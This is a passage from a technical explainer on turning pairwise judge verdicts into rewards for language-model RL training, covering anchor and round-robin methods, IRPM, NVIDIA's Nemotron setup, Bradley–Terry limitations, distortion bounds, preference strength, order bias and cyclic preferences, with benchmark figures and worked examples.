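Judging in both orders doubles each figure. For eight answers, four anchors take more calls than comparing every pair, and only three or fewer would save any. The saving appears in larger groups, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. (The RRC paper gives this growth as $m \log m$ for $m$ answers, which is too low.)

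### What the RRC experiments found

To compare these rewards, Wang and colleagues trained judges on about 40,000 human-labelled pairs, then used the judges to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on 7,500 prompts. The policy wrote eight answers per prompt, and the anchor method used eight anchors. The main test, AlpacaEval2, uses a language model to compare the policy's answers to 805 requests with an older GPT-4 model's answers, and adjusts the results for length. The table shows the results for 8-billion-parameter judges and a policy that reasons before answering.

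| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| Probability against one reference | 35.8 | 10.5 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 13.2 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 10.6 |
| Wins within the group, eight votes per comparison | 40.0 | 15.2 |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.8 |

Counting wins against anchors contributed 3.6 points of the 5.5-point gain over the probability reward, and voting contributed the other 1.9. The gain from counting wins looks fairly solid, since the method also helped with 3-billion-parameter judges and with a policy from the Qwen family. Voting is less dependable. When the policy answered without reasoning first, using eight votes lowered its score from 35.2% to 34.8%. The difference between using anchors and comparing responses within the group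 is too small to rank the two methods on 805 requests.

Counting wins takes more judgements than reading one probability, and the extra judgements alone could explain the gain. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the probability method as many judgements as the others, using the 3-billion-parameter judge. The probability method scored 32.8% with a majority vote and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4% for counting wins within the group and 35.8% for counting wins against anchors. Spreading judgements over several opponents therefore seems to work better than repeating the same comparison.

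Training times are a poor guide to how much computation the judging takes. The anchor method made 64 comparisons per prompt and finished sooner than the method that made 28. Using eight votes per comparison raised the anchor method's total to 512 judgements but added only 1.2 hours. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge alongside the training, which can keep much of the judging from adding to the training time. With a larger judge or less spare hardware, a slowdown like the one at Meta is more likely.

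Most of the benefit from adding anchors came with the first 8 to 16. With 256, the results levelled off or fell slightly, possibly because the extra anchors were too similar to add information.

### Training directly on the verdict

Online DPO uses the verdict directly in its loss, without converting it to a reward. Eight answers split into four separate pairs need only four comparisons, or eight if each pair is judged in both orders.

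Each comparison matters more, though, because a wrong verdict pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction on that pair. When rewards are win rates over eight answers, a wrong verdict shifts only two of them, by 1/7 each. The developer could have the judge compare more answers and then train on the best and the worst, but this gives up most of the saving in comparisons.

Xu and colleagues object that DPO treats an answer as a single action, so it can't assign credit to individual words. This objection supports their PPO method, which estimates the value of an answer as it is generated, but not GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Ordinary DPO reached 29.8% on AlpacaEval2 in the RRC experiments, but it learned from a fixed set of pairs, so the result is weak evidence about online DPO.

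### Training a pointwise judge on pairs

Another way to avoid the extra computation is to use comparisons only to train the judge. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that reads one answer, writes a critique and gives a score, although its training data contain only pairs. J1's pointwise version also learned from pairs, but IRPM compares each score with the average of several scores for the other answer, which makes the training signal less noisy.

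Suppose the judge scores the better answer four times and gives 8, 7, 5 and 8, with a mean of 7. It scores the worse answer 6, 4, 7 and 5, with a mean of 5.5. Each score for the better answer earns +1 if it is above the worse answer's mean of 5.5 and −1 otherwise, so the 5 earns −1. Each score for the worse answer earns +1 if it is below the better answer's mean of 7 and −1 otherwise, so the 7 earns −1. GRPO then normalises the rewards within each set of four.

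Song and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge in proportion to how strongly its scores favoured the better answer, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Training collapsed because the judge could always increase its reward slightly by widening the gap between the scores, so they drifted to the extremes. The simple comparison with a mean gives the judge no such incentive once the scores are in the right order.

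Using preference strength also improved an 8-billion-parameter judge. Leaving out pairs that annotators had marked as nearly equal raised its average accuracy on two benchmarks by 2.2 points, and requiring a wider margin for the strongest preferences added another 1.1 points.

A fair test of the method uses the same 32-billion-parameter base model and the same 21,000 pairs for each kind of judge. On RM-Bench, the pairwise judge scored 84.3%, compared with 79.6% for IRPM and 74.3% for a scalar model. IRPM did best on JudgeBench with 74.6%, followed by the pairwise judge with 71.1% and the scalar model with 68.9%. IRPM gave tied scores in 8.2% of benchmark cases. Averaging eight scores per answer reduced ties to 0.5% and raised IRPM's average over four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%.

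During policy training, IRPM needs one call per answer. Eight answers take 8 calls, compared with 32 for RRM, a pairwise judge that compared each answer with four others. The advantage grows with the number of answers, since 100 answers form nearly 5,000 pairs, according to the lay summary of *IRPM*. Compared with RM-R1, IRPM cut judging time from 560 to 210 seconds per step. Training the judge took 22 hours longer, but training the policy took 61 hours less, a net saving of 39 hours. The saving would be larger if the developer used the same judge for several policies.

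Training with IRPM also produced good policies, at least on questions with definite answers. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on parts of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, from 47.9% to 54.0%, a better result than training with RRM. To beat RM-R1, IRPM had to score each answer four times, which raised accuracy to 56.6% but brought the number of calls back to 32. These tests do not show whether separate scores are fine-grained enough for toasts and stories, where several answers may deserve the same score.

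### What laboratories use at scale

Laboratories use different methods to turn pairwise verdicts into rewards. ByteDance used a single anchor for its 70-billion-parameter model, while Alibaba and Baidu used random opponents for their writing models. NVIDIA's report on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a third method.

At each training step, the policy generates 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. Comparing every pair of answers to the same prompt would take 15,360 judgements per step from a reasoning judge with 235 billion parameters. NVIDIA instead arranges each prompt's answers in a circle and compares each answer with the next. This takes 2,048 judgements, and every answer is shown first once and second once, which reduces the effect of any preference the judge has for either position.

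If the judge gave only verdicts, four toasts arranged in a circle from best to worst would win 2, 1, 1 and 0 comparisons, leaving the second and third tied. NVIDIA's judge also gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the reward is the average of the answer's scores from its two comparisons. The judge therefore reads answers in pairs but returns something close to a pointwise score.

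If both answers in a pair get the same score, a separate ranking breaks the tie. The ranking, $s_r$, runs from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better):

$$s_1 \leftarrow s_1 + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_2 \leftarrow s_2 + (s_r - 3.5)$$

If two answers both score 4 and the ranking is 2, their adjusted scores are 5.5 and 2.5. This 3-point gap is wider than the 2-point gap between untied scores of 5 and 3, so a tied pair can affect the policy more than a pair whose original scores differ.

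Because each answer has its own score, NVIDIA can also adjust the reward for length. In early runs, the policy's responses grew rapidly, mostly in the reasoning, which is not shown to the judge. NVIDIA added a term that favours the shorter responses in each group and averages to zero, and a bonus of 0.5 for the shortest response if its quality score is in the top fifth. It applied both separately to the reasoning and the answer. Verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy. However, when the judge gives all 16 answers similar scores, these terms supply most of the differences in reward, and GRPO magnifies them.

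A later NVIDIA report, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), keeps the averaging and the length adjustments but returns to comparing every pair, citing signal quality. For a group of 16 answers, this takes 7.5 times as many judgements as comparing them in a circle.

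## What a pairwise comparison leaves out

If a judge compares all 120 pairs in a group of 16 answers and its choices are consistent, the developer gets a complete ranking. But the ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than another, or whether any of them is good. If the judge learned from many people's choices, the ranking also doesn't show how much each choice mattered to them.

### How much better the winner is

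Suppose four answers to one prompt have true qualities of 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 1 out of 10, and four answers to another prompt have 9, 3, 2 and 1. An accurate judge puts both groups in the same order, so win-rate rewards lead to the same GRPO advantages in both, although the true qualities would give very different ones:

| True qualities | Advantages from quality | Advantages from win rates |
|---|---|---|
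| 9, 8.9, 8.8, 1 | +0.61, +0.58, +0.55, −1.73 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 9, 3, 2, 1 | +1.69, −0.24, −0.56, −0.88 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

In the top group, the third answer is nearly as good as the best, but training on win rates makes the policy less likely to write it. In the bottom group, the same rewards reinforce an answer of quality 3. Wang and colleagues, whose RRC method counts wins, argue that win counts reflect the size of the quality gaps because the counts are graded. These two groups are a counterexample, at least for a judge whose verdicts never vary.

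The Bradley–Terry model can recover the gap between two responses' scores if people disagree about which is better. If a share $P$ of them prefers response A to response B, A's score minus B's is $\log \frac{P}{1-P}$. Mahan and colleagues apply the same conversion to a judge's probabilities.

If the qualities above were Bradley–Terry scores, 52.5% of people would prefer the 9 to the 8.9, and 99.8% would prefer the 9 to the 3. The near-even split shows that the first pair is close. Sun and colleagues show that the method works best on close pairs. An error in $P$ produces an error in the score difference that is roughly $1/(P(1-P))$ times as large. That factor is 4 for an even split and about 400 for the 9 against the 3.

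A judge that always prefers the 9 to the 8.9 removes this information. $P$ is 1 for both pairs, so the formula gives an infinite gap for both. As long as a scalar model trained on such verdicts has the order right, it can keep lowering its loss by spreading all its scores further apart. The final gaps depend on the network and on when training stops, not on how much better one answer is than the other.

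Majority voting has a similar effect. Suppose a judge picks the 9 over the 8.9 in five votes out of eight, and over the 3 in all eight. The majority verdict is the same in both cases, even though the vote shares differ. The RRC experiments used majority verdicts, so a developer who already collects eight votes could try keeping the shares instead. The shares would still be an imperfect measure of the difference in quality. If two answers are identical except for a typo, everyone prefers the clean one, so the formula treats a trivial improvement as a huge one.

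The practical effect of losing the gaps is hard to judge. Best-of-n uses only the top answer, so it isn't affected. In the RRC experiments, policies trained on win counts did better than one trained on a scalar model's scores, which in principle include the gaps.

### Whether any answer is good

Suppose a policy is asked for the capital of Australia and gives two answers, "Sydney" and "Auckland". Both are wrong, but the judge picks "Sydney" because it is at least in Australia, and training then makes that false answer more likely.

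Bradley–Terry scores can't reveal the problem. Take any number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$, and add it to the score of every answer to that prompt:

$$\big(r_A + c(x)\big) - \big(r_B + c(x)\big) = r_A - r_B$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change it. The constant can be +5 for a question about Australia and −3 for a request for a poem, and the scores will fit the comparisons equally well. A trained model gives the answer "Sydney" some score, but the data don't determine whether it should be higher or lower than a good poem's. Liu, Shi and Sun describe two ways to handle this: fix the constant by convention, or read the scores only as rankings. Fixing the constant makes the scores unique but adds no information about quality.

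Pairwise comparison is only partly responsible for the loss of information about absolute quality, because GRPO discards that information even when the judge supplies it. Rewards of 9, 8, 8 and 7 produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1. Even with perfect grades, GRPO would therefore reinforce the best of four bad answers. Adding a constant to all the rewards also doesn't change the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, because the constant cancels when the policy's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

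The absolute level of quality matters more for decisions around the training. A developer might want to drop prompts that the policy always fails, end a run that has stopped improving, or have the finished system admit ignorance when its best answer is poor. Some annotation schemes collect this information. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA let annotators mark that neither response was valid, then removed every pair that any annotator had marked this way. This keeps pointless comparisons out of the training data, but it also removes a record of which prompts the models could not answer.

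### How much the choice matters to different people

Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A and none from answer B, while the other 40% gain 10 units from B and none from A. A wins a majority vote, but its average benefit is 0.6 units and B's is 4.

Whether comparisons can reveal this depends on how reliably people choose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in scores is $b(u_A - u_B)$. The benefits to that person, $u_A$ and $u_B$, are on a scale from 0 to 1, and $b$ ($\beta$ in the paper) measures how reliably people pick the answer that benefits them more. On this scale, the majority gains 0.1 from A and the minority gains 1 from B. If $b$ is 10, members of the majority pick A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always picks B, so A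 gets 44% of the choices and loses. If $b$ is 100, hardly anyone makes a mistake, and A wins with 60%. More reliable annotators lead to the worse outcome because even a small benefit is then enough to decide almost every choice.

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the trained policy, in the worst case over all possible populations. They analyse one prompt at a time and allow unlimited comparisons, so a shortage of data plays no part. If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

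$$\frac{b}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-b}}{1 - e^{-b}}$$

This is 1.08 when $b$ is 1, 5.0 when $b$ is 10, and close to $b/2$ for larger values.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons contain no information about which answer is best. Let $b$ be 10, and suppose 4.8% of people gain 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. The remaining 95.2% gain 0.01 from every answer except the special one. The minority's strong preference exactly offsets the majority's weak one, so every pair splits 50–50. The special answer has an average benefit of 0.048, five times that of any other, but the data look the same whichever answer is special. A training method can only guess, and with many answers the guess is almost always wrong.

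Methods differ in how close they come to this bound. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit beats on average, and reaches the bound exactly. Ordinary RLHF fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to everybody and then maximises them. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most the square of the bound, or 25 when $b$ is 10, and for large $b$ it can be about twice the bound. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in $b$. The same results apply to DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

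The exponential case is less alarming because most of its comparisons involve an answer that the reference policy almost never writes. The scores of the likely answers therefore depend mainly on how they compare with that irrelevant answer. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when people compare answers the policy tends to write. The result gives more reason for caution about public preference data from other models than about comparisons a developer collects on the policy's own answers.

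These figures are all worst cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) examines something closer to a typical case, using people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the benefit with ratings they had held back. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in whichever group fared worst. A policy that could treat groups differently reduced this to 1.08.

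The method requires specifying in advance which groups matter and which users belong to them, though the groups may overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1. The experiment involves only four coffees, a much simpler case than open-ended conversation, and simulated choices can't show whether real people choose as the model assumes. Still, it suggests that the loss can be modest and that knowing something about the user removes much of it.

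### The same loss when everyone agrees

The problem doesn't require people with different tastes. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), Zhao, Dai and Awasthi assume that every answer has one true value and that every comparison is correct. The questions take the place of the voters. They describe training as choosing among strategies that a model already has, such as answering directly or checking its work, when the model can't fully tell which questions need which strategy. With numbers filled in, their simplest example looks like this:

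| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Check the work | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Third strategy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Answering directly wins four of the nine comparisons, checking wins three and the third strategy wins two. A model that has to use one strategy for all three questions should check its work, but training on win counts teaches it to answer directly. Checking is nearly the best strategy for every question but never the best, and the comparisons don't record how close it comes.

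The general result covers every training method and every model with far more possible questions than strategies. For some objective, the best reachable policy is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of strategies. More data would not help, because the proof already allows unlimited comparisons.

Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, noisy choices help by revealing the gaps between values. But Zhao and colleagues also examine a version in which people choose A with probability $u_A/(u_A + u_B)$, and there the factor grows at least as fast as $S$. Because this version depends only on ratios, values of 0.8 and 0.4 lead to the same choices as 0.02 and 0.01, so the comparisons can't show which question has more at stake. Zhao and colleagues consider such assumptions about noise mostly impossible to verify.

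They also tested whether annotators discourage backtracking, where a model stops to reconsider a step. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them. It preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases, whether its instructions were detailed or minimal. The test is limited because it used one older model instead of human annotators, and because the direct answer was always correct, so backtracking could not improve the result. The problem should also be smaller when the judge sees only the final answer, as in NVIDIA's training runs.

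In this theory, a suitable method can keep the distortion below a fixed constant if the developer adds a little numerical feedback, with the number of absolute judgements proportional to $(\log S)^2$. Zhao and colleagues suggest flagging especially bad answers or recording how strong a preference is.

### Recording the strength of a preference

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five annotators whether the winning answer was slightly better, better or much better. They coded these levels as $m$ = 1, 2 and 3 and compared two ways of using them to train a scalar reward model:

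$$\text{margin loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$
$$\text{scaled loss} = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is then 0.31. If annotators marked the chosen answer "much better", the scaled loss is 0.94, the same as if the pair appeared three times in the data. The margin loss is 2.13, because it requires a wider gap for stronger preferences.

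With a 70-billion-parameter base model, the reward model scored 91.5% on RewardBench when trained with either the ordinary or the margin loss, and 92.7% with the scaled loss. NVIDIA later used the scaled loss for HelpSteer3-Preference. But the scaled loss is not always better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the scaled and margin losses on three smaller base models and two datasets. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six combinations on RewardBench, but in only two on RM-Bench.

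The scaled loss can also account for some annotators having stronger preferences than others. If 60% of annotators mark A as slightly better (weight 1) and 40% mark B as much better (weight 3), the total weights are 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B. The loss is lowest when the model gives A a one-in-three chance of winning, so B gets the higher score even though most annotators preferred A.

NVIDIA's data cleaning would prevent this. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept only the three annotations that were most alike. If three of five annotators chose A slightly and two chose B strongly, the cleaning would drop the two votes for B and label the pair "A is slightly better". They also dropped pairs where the remaining three annotations still differed widely or averaged out to a tie. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The cleaning makes sense if most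 disagreement comes from carelessness, but if it comes from people who need different things, the cleaning removes the information that would reveal margins and strength.

The weights are arbitrary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a version in which each answer is labeled separately as good, normal or bad, and the labels determine whether a pair gets a weight of 1, 3 or 10. A pair of good answers gets 1, and a good answer paired with a bad one gets 10.

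Afsharrad and colleagues avoid choosing weights by hand. Their method divides the scale of score differences into intervals, one for each level of preference, and learns the boundaries from the data. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the strength of the preference to within one level in 72.5% of cases. The best of three alternatives, with boundaries fitted after training, did so in 48.7%. The gains in ranking accuracy were less consistent, and the best version of the method came first in seven of twelve comparisons. They also report that when the method ranked a RewardBench pair incorrectly, the wrong answer led by 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for a baseline model. This difference is hard to interpret because the two models may use different scales, and the method's penalty on large boundaries may shrink all its scores.

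### Tying scores to a common standard

Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, but Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require this. If annotators compare an answer to prompt $x_1$ with an answer to prompt $x_2$, the difference in scores includes $c(x_1) - c(x_2)$, and the two prompt terms no longer cancel. With enough such comparisons, only one arbitrary constant remains for the whole dataset.

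Sun and colleagues also prove that comparing answers across prompts can make labels more accurate. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and larger differences are easier to see. In their model, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly at one level of variation in quality and 77.8% when the variation doubles. The proof assumes that accuracy depends only on the size of the difference in quality. But a sonnet and a tax calculation have few criteria in common, so choosing between them may be hard even when one is clearly good and the other clearly bad.

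GRPO would also lose much of the benefit of cross-prompt comparisons. They mainly show which prompts received better answers, and GRPO removes that information when it subtracts the group's mean reward. The comparisons are more useful to a developer who wants to filter prompts or track quality over time.

Anchors of known quality could restore both the level and the gaps. Suppose a person has graded three reference answers to each prompt at 2.5, 5 and 7.5. With an accurate judge, answers of quality 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 1 beat 3, 3, 3 and 0 anchors, and answers of quality 9, 3, 2 and 1 beat 3, 1, 0 and 0. The advantages become +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73 for the first group, and +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82 for the second, which are close to the advantages from the true qualities. The anchors in the ByteDance and RRC experiments had no such grades, so those results provide little evidence of how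 well this would work. Grading anchors for thousands of prompts would also be expensive.

For factual questions, using "I don't know" as the single anchor takes less compute. The wrong answers "Sydney" and "Auckland" should both lose to it, so both get the same reward and GRPO reinforces neither. This depends on the judge preferring "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer.

### Grading one answer at a time

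Pointwise grades show directly how good each answer is and how far apart two answers are, but they can miss differences that a comparison picks up. The HelpSteer2 annotators graded each of two answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then compared them. When both answers had the same grade, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Overall, the strength of the preference closely matched the difference in grades, with a correlation of 0.90.

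Annotators also agreed with one another more on comparisons (0.878) than on grades (0.791). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison data did not include near-ties, on which people are most likely to disagree.

Results for model judges are mixed. GPT-4.1 was better at choosing between long answers than at scoring them, but in the IRPM experiments the pairwise and pointwise judges each did better on some benchmarks.

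Grades also train reward models well. On the same prompts and answers, a scalar model trained only on helpfulness grades scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and one trained on comparisons with the scaled loss scored 92.7%. Training on grades first and then on comparisons with the scaled loss gave 93.7%. The differences are small and RewardBench is an easy test, but the results give no reason to discard grades that annotators have already supplied.

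A written rubric replaces the overall grade with specific questions. For the Australia prompt, it might ask whether the answer names Canberra and whether everything else in it is true. The judge answers yes or no to each question, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. An answer that meets nine out of ten criteria gets a much higher reward than one that meets three, regardless of the other answers in its group. The rubric's author can also give a high weight to a criterion that matters greatly to a few users, although the author then decides which criteria get that weight. GRPO still subtracts the group's mean reward, so the developer has to use the absolute reward separately, for example to skip prompts on which every answer fails the main criterion.

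Rubrics are easiest to write when the developer already knows what a good answer contains. Zhao and colleagues object to telling annotators which features to reward, because training should also be able to discover strategies that nobody specified. Rubrics are seriously limited for stories and speeches, where a list of criteria can describe competent work without capturing what makes one piece better than another.

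Training on general attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, also does not always improve a reward model. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, a model trained on five attributes scored 92.4% on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0% for one trained on helpfulness alone. Zhang and colleagues combined an ordinary scalar model with a separately trained attribute model. In best-of-n selection on prompts unlike the training data, the combination chose worse answers than the scalar model alone, because the attribute model had too little good training data. Training one shared network to produce both sets of scores solved the problem. This suggests that when reliable grades are scarce, absolute scores work better as a supplement to comparisons than as a replacement.

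## Handling comparisons that contradict one another

A pairwise judge may choose answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first. It may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In either case, no ranking fits all the verdicts, but the developer still has to turn them into a reward.

### How often the order changes the verdict

A judge has an order bias if it tends to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. The usual test is to judge each pair in both orders and count the pairs on which the verdicts conflict. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 13 judges, using 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which is closer to reinforcement learning, where every answer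 comes from the same policy.

| Judge | Conflicting pairs, easy (%) | Conflicting pairs, hard (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| People | 14.5 | 33.2 |

Different people judged the two orders, so the human figures include differences of opinion as well as order bias.

Some of the models' conflicts also arise by chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a test that repeated each comparison ten times in the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict every time on 76–82% of prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 92.5%. Developers should therefore repeat some comparisons in the same order before attributing every conflict to position.

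Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested newer judges on 200 school texts, compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict when the order was swapped in 80% of text pairs and 73% of essay pairs. For the school texts, it kept 96% of its verdicts on the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but only 66% on the closest pairs. When its two verdicts on a pair conflicted, it had favoured whichever came first in 97% of cases for the school texts, but in only 3% for the essays. A correction measured on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

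Brocai and Becker argue that conflicting verdicts on texts of similar quality do little harm, because the overall ranking depends mostly on pairs that are far apart in quality. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of text pairs, yet it ranked the texts about as accurately as GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%. This result is more reassuring for ranking texts of widely varying quality than for training a policy, because answers from one policy are often close in quality and GRPO magnifies small differences in reward.

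### Reducing order bias

The simplest remedy in training is to show the judge every labelled pair in both orders, so that position no longer predicts the label. In their pairwise framework at ByteDance, Xu and colleagues put both versions in the same training batch and added a penalty for asymmetry:

$$\text{penalty} = \big(P(A \text{ better} \mid A \text{ first}) - P(A \text{ better} \mid B \text{ first})\big)^2$$

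Suppose the judge gives A a 0.8 chance of being better when A comes first and 0.3 when B comes first. The penalty is 0.25, and the ByteDance researchers multiply it by 0.1 before adding it to the loss. If A is in fact better, the ordinary losses for the two orders are 0.22 and 1.20, so most of the correction on this pair still comes from the label. The penalty doesn't use the label, so a developer could also apply it to unlabelled answers from the current policy. It can't be the only training signal, though, because a judge that always outputs 0.5 would have a penalty of zero.

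This penalty suits an answer-only judge. A reasoning judge can instead train on J1's reward for judging a pair correctly in both orders, which GRPO does not cancel.

Averaging over the two orders, as the ByteDance anchor reward does, works with any judge. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 average to 0.55, a slight preference for A. But 0.56 and 0.54 also average to 0.55, and they come from a judge barely affected by the order. Recording the gap as well as the average is useful because the average alone does not show how unreliable the comparison was.

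If the judge gives only verdicts, two conflicting verdicts average to a tie. In GRPO, each answer can receive half a win. Online DPO needs a winner and a loser, so the developer can discard the pair. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) supports discarding such pairs. For the four judges tested, verdicts matched the JudgeBench reference on 60–69% of pairs where the verdict stayed the same when the answer order was swapped, but on only 47–51% of pairs where it did not, which is no better than chance.

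Discarding pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped can remove much of the data. With GPT-5-Chat as the judge, it would have removed 44% of the hard pairs in Feng and colleagues' test. The remaining pairs tend to be easier, so the policy gets less feedback on fine distinctions. A judge that always prefers the longer answer also gives the same verdict in both orders, so consistency is not evidence that a verdict is right.

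In the *Will the Judge Flip?* experiments, a simple classifier could use the judge's internal activations from seeing a pair in one order to predict whether the verdict would change when the order was reversed. Its predictions were better than those from a combination of other features, including the judge's choice. A developer might use such a classifier to decide which pairs need a second judgement, instead of judging every pair in both orders.

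### Why no set of scores fits a cycle

Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% chance of winning requires a score difference of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Going round the cycle, the three differences would have to add up to 2.54. But for any scores,

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

The best fit therefore has to compromise. At the lowest loss, the model predicts the right total number of wins for each answer. Each answer wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, or half overall, so the condition for A is

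$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A - r_C) = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1$$

The same holds for B and C. Equal scores satisfy all three conditions, and no other set of differences gives a lower loss. The fitted model predicts 50% for every pair, although every pair in the data splits 70–30. More data can't help, because the model can't represent the pattern.

If each answer's reward is its win rate and the judge's verdicts form a cycle among a group of three answers, each answer wins once, so every advantage in GRPO is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

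A *general preference model* avoids this limitation by reading both answers and returning the probability that one beats the other, without assuming that either has a score of its own. An ordinary pairwise judge already has this form. The difficulty for the developer is deciding what the policy should do with preferences that form a cycle.

### How often cycles occur

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in comparisons of four answers to the same prompt. GPT-5.2 produced at least one cycle on 5.0% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8.2%. The rate depends on how readily the judge declares ties, and a judge that called every pair a tie would produce no cycles but would be useless. With one judge, changing the instructions reduced cycles from 6.7% to 2.3% of prompts, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.8%.

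A low rate of cycles per triple can also look high when it is counted per set of answers, because larger sets contain more triples. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8–4.1% of triples formed a cycle, yet 33–50% of documents had at least one. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a rate of 1% produces a cycle in many documents. The cycles were concentrated in a few documents. In the worst document, Mistral Small's verdicts formed cycles in 30% of triples, more than the 25% expected from coin tosses.

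Brocai and Becker found essentially no strict cycles. They judged every pair in both orders and treated conflicting verdicts as ties, which removes many of the uncertain comparisons that can complete a cycle. Most of the remaining inconsistencies were milder cases in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A does not tie with C. These occurred in 4–14% of triples for most judges. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines this kind of inconsistency separately. It need not be a mistake, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

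Verdicts are more likely to be inconsistent when the answers are similar. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent in 4.0% of cases when the three models being compared differed clearly in ability and in 8.5% when they were closely matched. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent in 21–23% of cases, however closely the models were matched. Order bias caused only part of the inconsistency.

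There is less direct evidence about people. Feng and colleagues counted how many of the 30 verdicts on a question, two for each pair, would have to change to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. On the hard questions, the count was 6.5 for people, 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, and such pairs account for 5.0, 6.5 and 3.75 of those totals, respectively. The measure therefore mostly repeats the result of the swap test, and it doesn't show how often any one person's preferences form a cycle.

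### How consistent people can produce a cyclic majority

Suppose three answers explain compound interest with a formula (A), a worked example (B) and a story (C). A third of users rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each user's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, long known in the study of voting.

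*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can put every pair in the order the majority prefers if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. This applies to any scoring rule, not just Bradley–Terry. In a simulation that split a population at random among the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the splits produced a cycle.

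They also showed that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows, assuming that people's rankings contain a good deal of randomness and that no answer is overwhelmingly better than another. The result matters less in practice, because nearly all real users would reject some answers, and because one cycle among a thousand answers leaves most comparisons consistent.

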